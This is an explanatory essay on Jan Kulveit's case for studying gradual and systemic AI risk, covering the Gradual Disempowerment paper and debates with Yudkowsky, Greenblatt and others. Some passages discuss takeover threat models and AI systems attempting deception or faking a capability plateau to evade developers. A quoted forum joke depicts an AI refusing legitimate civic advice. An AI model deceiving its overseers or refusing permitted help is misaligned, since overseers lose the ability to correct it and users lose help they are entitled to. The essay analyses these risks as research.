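# Jan Kulveit's case for studying systemic and gradual AI risks

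## The objection to studying one AI system at a time

Jan Kulveit is an AI safety researcher in Prague who argues that the field puts too much of its effort into alignment, which means getting individual AI systems to pursue what people want. He does not deny that this work matters, but he questions whether people would still be in control of their economies and governments if every AI did what its makers wanted.

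An AI's principal is the person, group or institution whose wishes it should serve. Single-single alignment means getting one AI system to do what one principal wants. This problem looks most urgent to people who fear a sudden takeover, in which one laboratory builds a system that surpasses human ability in a short time, perhaps by improving its own design. The system has goals that its makers did not intend, and it seizes power before anyone can stop it. In the hopeful version, the laboratory gets the goals right, and the system is then powerful enough to solve the remaining problems. In both versions, the outcome depends on whether one laboratory aligns one system.

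Kulveit began as a physicist, working on phase transitions, networks and complex systems, and was then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022) introduced the group Kulveit founded at Charles University after leaving Oxford. Kulveit's approach reflects this background in physics. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit told Daniel Filan that when many parts interact, the structure of the interactions can matter so much that one can ignore much of what happens inside each part.

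### Interfaces and coupling

The Prague group starts from what it calls an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. There is one between a developer and its AI, and another between a government and the AI laboratories under its laws. Each boundary has its own alignment problem, and researchers usually study one and set aside the rest.

Bracketing works when the problems are weakly coupled, meaning that solving one leaves the others mostly unchanged. Researchers can then solve them one at a time and combine the results. This fails under strong coupling, because a solution at one interface changes the problem at the next. The group typically objects to the plan to align the first powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) with its creators and trust it to then handle politics well. The group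 put "significant probability mass" on the interfaces being strongly coupled, but did not claim to know that they are.

One of the group's examples is a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people, and that its developers have successfully aligned. The group gave the case one sentence, so the details here are an illustration. Suppose a political party owns the system. The system does what the party asks, so it meets the standard of single-single alignment. It works out which argument moves which voter, and opinion shifts. Election results come to reflect what the party's software could persuade citizens of more than what they wanted before. Rival parties and foreign states with a stake in the outcome buy persuaders of their own. The winners then write the rules for AI companies, including the one that built the system. All this happens without the AI disobeying anyone, and better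 alignment makes the effect larger, because a persuader that kept straying from the party's message would be less useful to it. How large such effects would be is an empirical question, and the group offered no measurements.

The group credited others who had raised this objection earlier, in particular Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Their report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts cases by the number of human parties and then the number of AI systems: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. In what they called the multiplicity thesis, Critch and Krueger argued that a single/single case will not stay one for long. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they did not fully expect to succeed. They also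 have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to reproduce what they have seen.

Preparing for the multi/multi case in advance may not be necessary. As evidence for optimism, Critch and Krueger noted that governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and that a loose community of engineers has governed the internet's protocols by rough consensus. As a counterexample, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' trading algorithms produced together. They did not judge which precedent fits AI better, but recommended technical work on multi/multi problems as a precaution because the world may become unstable before it has the solutions. Kulveit's group goes further, arguing that strong coupling would distort work on the single/single problem itself.

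### Agents made of agents

The group's most ambitious project is about what it calls hierarchical agency. Kulveit uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for an agent, which is whether describing something in terms of its goals is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormous physical description. By this test, a company, its departments and the people in them are all agents. A superagent is a group of agents, such as a company, that can itself be described as having goals.

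Game theory gives a precise account of threats, cooperation and cheating among agents on the same level, such as two firms or two states. Kulveit complains that nothing as good exists for the relation between a company and its own members. Social choice theory covers the upward direction, from individual votes to a collective decision. But it treats the result as a decision rather than as another agent with its own aims, so it can't easily express a company's wish for more loyal employees. Models of markets and traders cover both directions but allow little beyond bids and trades. Kulveit's favourite hard case is a cult, whose members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group yet approve of what they are doing. Because their preferences match the cult's on paper, comparing preferences reveals no problem. In a later dialogue, *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) asked for a theory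 that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level, can represent conflict between levels, and has room for goals and beliefs.

It is debatable whether the gap is as wide as Kulveit thinks. A commenter on the 2022 statement pointed to organisational economics, which has extensive game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors, though it too has unsolved problems. The group itself had acknowledged partial answers in several disciplines. Two years later, Kulveit described the formal theory to Filan as "a bit of a moonshot" and did not claim to have it.

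AI could change superagents that already exist, such as companies. Part of a company's thinking happens in people's heads and part in spreadsheets. A company could move more and more of that thinking to AI and remain recognisably the same company, while its people came to matter less. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit and five co-authors, is built on a mechanism of this sort. One reader of *Hierarchical Agency* asked whether the key question was still whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit replied that the top layer need not be the powerful one, giving the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which is a superagent with little power. That is true, but it only partly answers the worry, because if a single AI did hold most of the power, its goals would still matter more than anything else, wherever it sat in the hierarchy.

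The Prague group's other picture of the future is an ecosystem of AI services, unequal in power and specialisation, in which no single agent can take over the rest. It comes from Eric Drexler, whose report *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one rational mind with a goal. Drexler pointed out that developers produce systems that perform tasks, and that a world full of such services could gradually automate human work without containing anything much like a mind. The danger is then that a pattern arises among the services, acquires some agency and starts to pursue ends that nobody chose. Kulveit later used the term "ecosystem alignment" for keeping human values alive in such a system.

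### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the sudden-takeover view, replied in the comments on *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* that the interface between developers and one AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than every other, and different in kind. He acknowledged that an employee could sell a laboratory's code to China and that governments have no idea what is going on. But he argued that guarding secrets and persuading ministers take skills unrelated to those for building a very intelligent machine that does not kill everyone, and that nobody had a plan for building one.

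Yudkowsky then argued that researchers who can make no progress on the deadly problem switch to one that looks less unsolvable and draw a neat graph on which the two appear related. He said that those who understand the technical difficulty stay fairly quiet because they do not know what to say, so the eager recruits are disproportionately people who do not understand it. In a follow-up he softened this a little, saying that work on governance could leave the world better placed to use a technical miracle, as long as the people doing it admit that they need the miracle.

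The reply includes both a ranking of the interfaces and a claim that they are separate, and the ranking could be right even if the claim is wrong. Aligning an AI may be by far the hardest task on the list, but politics may still determine how long laboratories get to work on it and how many people they can assign to it. Few researchers have drifted away to Kulveit's kind of work. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole cluster of work that includes his has the equivalent of five to ten full-time people. A commenter who defended the group's idea also denied that it was mainly about governance. On this reading, the interfaces raise the more basic question of what it would mean to align anything with a principal whose own wishes conflict.

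Kulveit tried to name the intuition behind his disagreement with Yudkowsky rather than rebut him point by point. He thought Yudkowsky divided AI systems sharply into weak ones, which cannot kill anyone or help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects mostly continuous change. Politics and daily life would then become strange well before any AI was decisive, and the strongest AI at any moment would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back against a takeover. He therefore thought that the plan of having a leading team's aligned AGI take charge and stop all the others was implausible and dangerous.

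### How much depends on continuity

Kulveit expanded on this point in a 2022 post, *Continuity Assumptions*. From a distance a cliff and a very steep slope look alike, but only the slope has points partway up. If AI progress is a slope, there will be systems that are fairly general but bad at planning a takeover, and systems that attempt deception and do it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training, catch a clumsy attempt, slow down and learn from it. They would get more than one try, and might use each aligned system to help align its successor. Kulveit added that none of this amounts to safety, because people could conceivably align individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is happening around them.

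Several readers doubted that continuity was the real point of disagreement. One, whose reaction had been close to Yudkowsky's, said that it was not the crux. Another objected that Kulveit had put three assumptions under one label:

- models that behave very differently lie far apart in the space of possible models;
- the rise to superhuman AI will be slow;
- people can build an AI too weak to be an existential danger and yet strong enough to help substantially with alignment.

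Kulveit granted in *Continuity Assumptions* that continuity in one respect does not imply continuity in another, but added that in practice the assumptions seem strongly correlated. That correlation is among researchers' opinions, so it is weak evidence about how AI will develop.

The argument depends mostly on the possibility of a weak but helpful AI, which smooth progress does little to settle. A commenter on the post noted that even a gentle curve passes a point where an AI could kill everyone and another where people with AI help could end the danger. The curve's smoothness does not determine which comes first or how fast progress is. A system might go from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours without a mathematical discontinuity. Kulveit answered that developers with sensible oversight would notice and stop near the human level. The commenter, who expected the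 climb to take a year or two, thought that competition would rule out a pause. Someone else observed that a misaligned system could fake a plateau.

Kulveit prefers a path on which no single AI is ever able to kill everyone. That would require defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids and many other threats. People who must obey laws and cannot fully trust their own AIs would have to build each defence in time. It would also require that no developer pull far ahead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage during gradual progress, gives Kulveit qualified support. If the leader produces only a small part of the general progress, its lead, measured in calendar time, shrinks as everyone speeds up.

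Much of the disagreement is about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky's argument requires dangerous abilities to arrive before sufficiently helpful ones, or too fast for anyone to respond, while Kulveit's requires progress to be gradual and widely shared. Some points don't depend on either forecast. The persuasion example requires only an AI that is persuasive and obedient, and the theory of superagents is already missing today. Yudkowsky is also right, however AI develops, that secrecy, lobbying and machine learning are different skills.

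Progress since 2022 has been very fast, and so far it has passed through many intermediate systems, as Kulveit expected. By December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and developers can study misbehaviour in models that are not able to take over. This is weaker support for Kulveit than it might be, because the threshold that worries Yudkowsky is at a higher level of capability. Kulveit's forecast of strange politics is hard to score because it included no measure of strangeness. The evidence is mixed on whether one developer will outrun the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have public models near the frontier, and the best Chinese open models are some months behind. But the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and AI does a growing share of their research. The more of a leading laboratory's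 progress comes from its own AI, the less the argument about shrinking leads applies to it.

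## How people could lose influence without an AI takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures even if AI improves as gradually as Kulveit expects and no system ever tries to seize power. They also argued that the loss could become permanent. Kulveit and Douglas wrote the paper with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They released it in January 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, published a shorter version that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

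The paper is about societal systems, meaning large structures such as the economy, a state or a culture, which people influence and which shape their lives. A societal system is aligned, in the paper's usage, to the extent that it gives people what they want. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over these systems as AI replaces people in them. The paper's six claims come down to four premises and a conclusion:

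1. Societal systems now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose but mostly because the systems need human labour and thinking.
2. AI will take over more and more of that labour and thinking, because whoever keeps people in those roles will lose to competitors who don't.
3. A system that needs people less will serve them less. Where it already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
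4. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others.

Conclusion: people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even lose the means to stay alive.

Some critics think that obedient AI would prevent all this, which is a separate dispute. The premises themselves don't require any AI to disobey.

### Two kinds of alignment

Explicit alignment happens when people deliberately steer a societal system, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment happens when a system serves people because it depends on their labour and thinking. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas make available without anyone having to vote for it. They do this mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay them because the customers also do useful work.

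Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit alignment contributes more than explicit alignment, because ordinary decisions about working and buying vastly outnumber deliberate attempts to change the system. Much explicit alignment also depends on the implicit kind, since a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. But they point out that nobody has ever seen a large society without implicit alignment, so its contribution can't be measured. The boundary between the two kinds is also blurred, as the paper lists consumer choice as explicit in one place and treats everyday shopping as the main implicit force in another. This matters little for the argument, because both depend on people having money.

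In the Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind, but he was far from convinced and asked when humans were ever in control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that no single body was ever in charge, but that human preferences, very unequally weighted, shaped events more than anything else. Systems that strayed too far from what people needed eventually broke down. This is a modest version of the first premise. It is compatible with long periods of tyranny, and history supports it reasonably well.

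### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century. Workers spend their wages, and firms profit by making what those workers want. If AI does the work more cheaply, money that had paid wages goes to whoever owns or supplies the AI, and firms have less reason to make things for people who depend on wages.

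Competition pushes firms to replace staff with AI even if their managers would rather keep them. A company that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that does not. A firm can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to employees but mostly not to software. People also have less reason to learn a skill that they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

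Wages may give little warning. In the paper's simple model, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, because automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete.

The history of technology supports the premise about competition but not the second premise, about replacement, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. The second premise is therefore an extrapolation from what AI can do now to what it will be able to do, and *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that it breaks with the historical pattern.

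Even if wages disappear, people could live on what they own. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of small groups using AI to take power, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson expects economic power to end up with a small fraction of people, which would be bad but would not disempower humanity.

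Kulveit replied that property rights need a state to enforce them, so more would depend on the state. Another reply in his defense compared a worker who loses her savings but can still earn a living with a pensioner who loses her pension and may starve. Duvenaud acknowledged in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to capture "some small rent forever", and thought only that they would be very vulnerable. So the economic argument supports the claim that people would lose security and bargaining power, but it doesn't establish that everybody would lose their income.

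### States

Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on taxes from skilled work has a reason to provide schools and a functioning legal system, and one that needs a large and motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues draw this account partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive European states to their dependence on the people they ruled. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup. AI could generate the revenue, do the officials' work and operate the weapons, and it could help a government detect unrest before it grew.

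The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its income mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to states that would depend on AI taxes, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public jobs, health care and cheap fuel. These two monarchies are better examples of people living fairly comfortably with little say in how they are governed.

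Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy with an established tax system before it found oil, and it has remained one. No rentier state has tested the extreme case, because they all still need soldiers, officials and workers, some of them from abroad. Mowshowitz, who accepts the paper's conclusion, doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he alluded to Mitt Romney's 2012 remark about the 47% of Americans who pay no income tax but can still vote. He thinks ordinary people are protected because they can rebel and because the system needs their labour.

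A more basic objection to the third premise is that societies already support many people who produce nothing, such as children, retired people and those too ill to work. So it can't be a general rule that states abandon people they don't need. But most of these people have worked, will work later or have relatives who work. A government that mistreated them would anger workers and soldiers it does need. This protection has sometimes failed, as when Nazi Germany murdered disabled people it regarded as a burden.

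In the paper's scenario, there is no longer a group of people whose usefulness protects everyone else. Historically, governments have tended to treat people better when they needed those people. There is no historical example of a whole population becoming unnecessary, and nobody knows how far affection, law and habit would protect people if that happened.

### Culture

The argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Beliefs, customs and stories compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones also spread, by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. Culture's dependence on people therefore limited how harmful it could become.

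AI can write, select and pass on ideas itself. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues note that a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. They regard the harm as small. The pattern may have lasted partly because machines could easily reproduce it. It still needed fascinated humans to spread it at first, so it falls well short of a culture that can continue without people.

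Davidson found the point about the missing limit persuasive, but was much less persuaded that it leads to disempowerment. He argued that people choose what to watch and read as long as they have money, and that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, while others will imitate those who flourish. In the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that this argument treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was American political discussion online, where anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence some very rich Americans, even though the people running the accounts have almost no economic power.

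The example shows that influence doesn't require wealth, though the people running those accounts have human motives. The historical limit was also loose. It worked through the collapse of whole communities, and the authors mention ideologies that led to genocide before it took effect. A world without the limit could be worse, but how much worse is speculation.

### How a remedy can move the problem

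If the economy stops serving people, the state might correct it, and culture might correct the state if it also stops serving them. The paper's fourth premise is that such correction is unreliable, because one system can also harm another through the same channels. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. But the example also suggests that correction can work, since many governments did restrict smoking, though only after a long time.

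"Gradual Disempowerment" uses redistribution as its main example. Suppose that AI has taken most jobs, and a government taxes the profits and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food and rent homes again, but they now depend on the government for their income, while the government depends much less on their work for revenue. It would lose little revenue by cutting the payments or attaching conditions to them, so it has less reason to care about its citizens. The AI companies are in a stronger position than the citizens because the budget depends on them.

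In his interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said that people without jobs would have time for full-time activism, and that a government might restrict protest simply to keep functioning. If the total budget for payments were fixed, people would also have a reason to oppose each other's claims, though he granted that citizens might instead win a larger total for everyone. According to the paper, giving voters more direct power over the state would not clearly help, because it would expose the state more to a culture that AI was shaping.

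Giving people capital instead of an annual payment could weaken the new dependence. Davidson suggested in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone a one-time grant of investments and let them spend only the returns. Citizens would not have to fight over the budget every year, but they would still need the state to protect their property.

Kulveit, writing for himself and not for his co-authors, has compared discussions of these problems to a shell game in which the pea is always under another cup. He borrowed the comparison from another writer on AI alignment. An economist says the state will handle redistribution, someone who studies the state says democratic values will keep it honest, and someone who studies culture hopes for an economic or political solution. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but he objects that each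 specialist relies on a system that is losing its need for people at the same time and for the same reason.

That is a good question to ask of any proposed solution, but it doesn't show that all the solutions fail. Davidson wondered why the three systems, which start out in fairly good condition, wouldn't keep one another that way. A reply from the paper's side was that the feedback can easily go the other way. That is true, so the fourth premise shows that failures can spread, but not that they will spread faster than people correct them.

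### Losing power and losing the means to live

Relative disempowerment means losing influence while still living well, and absolute disempowerment means losing the means to meet basic needs. Duvenaud described to Rob Wiblin a family that lives in great luxury on an acre of land and has opted out of an economy it neither understands nor directs. He thinks this relative disempowerment could last a long time. In his scenario, the economy eventually doubles so many times that land or energy becomes scarce, and the government comes to see it as selfish to spend an acre on a few human brains when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. If the family then loses the land and can't afford to live anywhere else, its disempowerment becomes absolute.

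Prices alone could have the same effect. Suppose people's incomes grow tenfold while the whole economy grows a thousandfold. They can buy far more of anything factories can make cheaply. But if the price of land rises in step with the economy, they can afford only a hundredth as much land as before. This would not happen if people already owned enough land, or if the law reserved some for them.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, questioned whether a relative loss of influence is bad at all. Commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, he pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Barnett argued that humans could likewise trade with AIs whose goals differ from theirs and live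 off their property, as retired people do. He added that if AIs have interests that matter morally, their gains count too.

Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what people would have to sell when machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, which the law would protect just as it now protects each individual from the far greater power of everyone else. Turner doubted that such laws would bind superintelligent AIs, and asked whether chimpanzees could have made a law to keep humans out of their habitat. He added that if AIs invest better than people, they will eventually own nearly everything.

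Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning. They had land and political connections and could see industry growing, yet they mostly failed to share in the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. Both readings leave out that human work was still in demand when aristocrats lost their position. Their children could become lawyers or engineers, and a country that needed such people had reason to treat them decently. Barnett is right that a smaller share of power need not mean a worse life, but the aristocrats' mild decline depended on the implicit alignment that, according to the paper, AI would remove.

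This does not refute the moral part of Barnett's objection, because someone who gives AIs' interests equal weight may accept a future that humans do not run. Duvenaud replied that people should keep enough control to decide for themselves whether to create such a future.

### Would people accept it?

The argument so far barely covers people fighting back, which is the focus of a critique by Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička examined the paper together with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objected that both treat technology as the force that moves history and the public as onlookers. Jedlička also argued that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses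 a trend.

Jedlička described several mechanisms that could affect how much influence people keep. People act on their beliefs about a technology, and this can change the outcome, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can also turn into organised movements. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, opposed by radicals who have lost work or autonomy to it. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform global decline is unlikely. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent and resist AI that limits their freedom.

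Jedlička used the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. He did not claim that the reaction would succeed. He wrote that some paths might still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, protest and revolution, and they use the case of redistribution to argue that a corrective response can backfire. But they never estimate how strong resistance would be, and the process they describe would be smooth only if resistance were weak. Kulveit's favourite comparison, the British monarchy, which still has its titles but has lost nearly all its power, has the same problem. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*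 objected that this was hardly a quiet process, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way with those examples in mind.

The historical record therefore supports Jedlička's view that there would be conflict, but it gives less reason to expect that the people resisting would win. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also mentions the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed writers. If the paper is right about where human influence comes from, resistance will work best early, while employers and governments still depend on people, though many of those people will still be benefiting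 from AI at that point.

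## Whether obedient AI would solve the problem

People who want to resist could have AI on their side too, if developers learn to make it obedient. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built the strongest objection to the paper on this possibility, in a comment under Kulveit's announcement of it. He doubted that gradual disempowerment would be an existential threat if developers solved single-single alignment cheaply, so that obedient AI cost little more than any other kind. He gave three reasons:

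- People will ask their AIs where a policy leads, and act on the answer.
- Owners and officials will want to keep their own power.
- Someone with 1% of the world's capital and a good AI representative can expect to keep about 1%.

Greenblatt did not claim that obedient AI would make the future safe. He regards power grabs by humans as a real danger, and he granted that AI aligned to a badly chosen target could be catastrophic. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he wrote that aligned AI representatives would mostly resolve the problem if they helped people use the power they have now. The “intelligence curse” is the related worry that the powerful will stop investing in people once AI does the work. He still found it quite plausible that a smaller group of humans would end up with much of the power.

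Much depends on how "existential" is defined. One commenter who shared Greenblatt's view said that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a billionaire took over the world and killed almost everyone except like-minded people. That outcome would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone, but it would not count as existential under a definition based on humanity's potential.

The objection exposes a gap in many stories about competition. Andrew Critch had described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone outside. Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked at what point a company aligned with its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Such a company could be just as automated and efficient as its rivals. Competition explains why the company would replace its staff, but explaining why its owners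 would lose out requires a further argument.

### Keeping one's share

The claim about the 1% rests on an assumption Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if an unaligned AI would get rich by building power stations, an aligned AI can build them for its owner.

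The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In symmetric games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow the same strategy, and both would win. But this proof works only for such games, and Christiano offered his version as an assumption for the sake of argument. *The strategy-stealing assumption* also describes exceptions. A majority can copy a minority's habit of working with people who share its values, but the minority gains less by copying the majority. A parliament with obscure rules may favour one set of values in a way that the other side can't imitate.

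Even where the assumption holds, people only keep the shares they already have. A person who owns nothing and lives on wages has no capital to keep, and AI takes away the wages. A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 post asked what an AI representative could do for a menial worker who is hopelessly outclassed by robots and has nothing to bargain with. The best answer is that most people still have votes and earnings, and a good adviser might tell them to turn these into property and legal guarantees early. Greenblatt's proposal depends on that timing, and he thought it somewhat unclear whether good advisers would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened.

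The assumption can also fail between two parties of equal strength, if one of them minds a disaster more than the other. A participant in a later forum discussion illustrated this with a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can concede, pass or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of victory and both of them a 40% chance of ruin. If A passes, B has the same options, except that B's button gives B the 60% chance of victory. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

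B would press the button because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from an even chance. A can work this out in advance, so it knows that passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to it. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and conceding is worth 2, so A concedes, and B gets its way without anyone taking the risk. A loses because it cares more than B about the alternatives and can't make itself care less. If it had cared as little as B, it would have pressed.

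Greenblatt answered that once developers have almost completely solved alignment, people who care mainly about the very long run are dividing something close to a fixed total, with a few exceptions. The other side replied that even the possibility of a destructive war means the total is not close to fixed. The game doesn't show how often threats of such a war would succeed, but the assumption that they never would is hard to justify when some states have nuclear weapons.

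In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and that the user may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to want it copied. Christiano replied that he meant broad preferences, such as making money while staying in control of the company that makes it. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to read "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that an AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano explained that he meant what the user would prefer on reflection, and another reader then listed six senses in which a preference can be short or long. Christiano added that the assumption could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

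### Whose AI it is

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that institutions build most AIs, mainly for institutions. Their leaders already follow the institution's logic. A chief executive who asks the company's AI whether to automate a department will get advice about what is good for the company, and may lose their job if they ignore it for the sake of the staff. Kulveit therefore thinks the open question is who the AI's principal is. Greenblatt is probably right that officials want to keep their power, but much of that power belongs to the office, and they keep it by doing what the office rewards.

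Greenblatt's proposal is partly an answer to this. He wants every person to have a representative that would notice if shareholders were losing control of a company, or if voters were losing control of a democracy. His critics doubt that the powerful would allow it. In the interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Duvenaud called AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but said a government would struggle to tolerate AIs that were really loyal to its citizens. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but it is less clear whether it should help them organise a very effective protest. Duvenaud could imagine a government whose own AIs do whatever it says, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

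A sardonic forum reply to such hopes imagined an AI that tells its user people are losing power and the remedy is a massive reform of the government. The AI then explains that it can't advise on destabilising the government, because its overseers wouldn't permit that, and offers some advice on mental health.

An AI representative could also be loyal to its citizen and still be outclassed. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined GPT-4 representing each citizen while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger model, and expected that the government would simply win over the citizen's representative. Another commenter argued that as long as AI takes skill to use, corporate lawyers and government departments will get more out of it than ordinary people do, and that by the time it no longer takes skill, it will already have made ordinary people's work worthless.

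This dilemma is slightly oversimplified. AI could become good enough to explain a bill to an ordinary voter well before it can do every job, and voters outnumber corporate lawyers. A further comment rightly noted that "the powerful" are not one group. Parties, firms and factions fight each other, and some of them would use their AIs to defend a system of redistribution that others were trying to corrupt. They would be possible allies for ordinary people, though more reliable ones if they needed ordinary people's votes.

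### Whether good advice would stop a race

Even if everyone has a loyal and capable adviser, they may still be in a race to the bottom, in which each of them does something harmful because the others will do it anyway. In reply to Greenblatt, Duvenaud said that the outcome depends on what it costs to avoid the race. Suppose ten companies each expect to lose £5 million from racing to automate. If they can write and police an agreement for £1 million each, good advisers will tell them to sign it. If policing it costs £8 million each, the sound advice is to race, so having good advisers doesn't change the outcome.

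AI could lower these costs by checking compliance and drafting better agreements, but it could also raise them. One of the paper's authors, replying to a discussion of Mowshowitz's review, asked whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In the author's example, several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit irrevocably to a threat, while the weaker states refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would later leave them worse off. The author was not certain which would happen.

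Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours a more everyday example. People who make clickbait videos often know that the videos aren't much use to anyone, but those who make something longer and more educational lose viewers. Giving each of them an aligned AI would not change what the market rewards. He also gave world wars as an example of disasters that people can see coming and make more likely by trying to avoid them.

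David Krueger, another co-author, argued that those who pause to consult will lose to those who don't. This seems weaker than Duvenaud's point, because an AI can answer a question in minutes. Any delay that matters would have to come from the people, who need time to read the answer, argue about it and get others to agree. That delay will probably matter more if AI speeds up everything else. An organisation could avoid it by letting the AI act on its own advice, but the people in charge would then have the final say only in name.

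Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that people would act on good advice even if they had time. He argued that an AI that follows people's preferences adds no wisdom of its own. Someone who doesn't want to hear that a policy will fail can avoid asking, or can prefer a more agreeable AI. If half the decision-makers ignore good advice, the race continues. Another participant in these debates cited climate change, on which governments have done too little despite decades of expert warnings.

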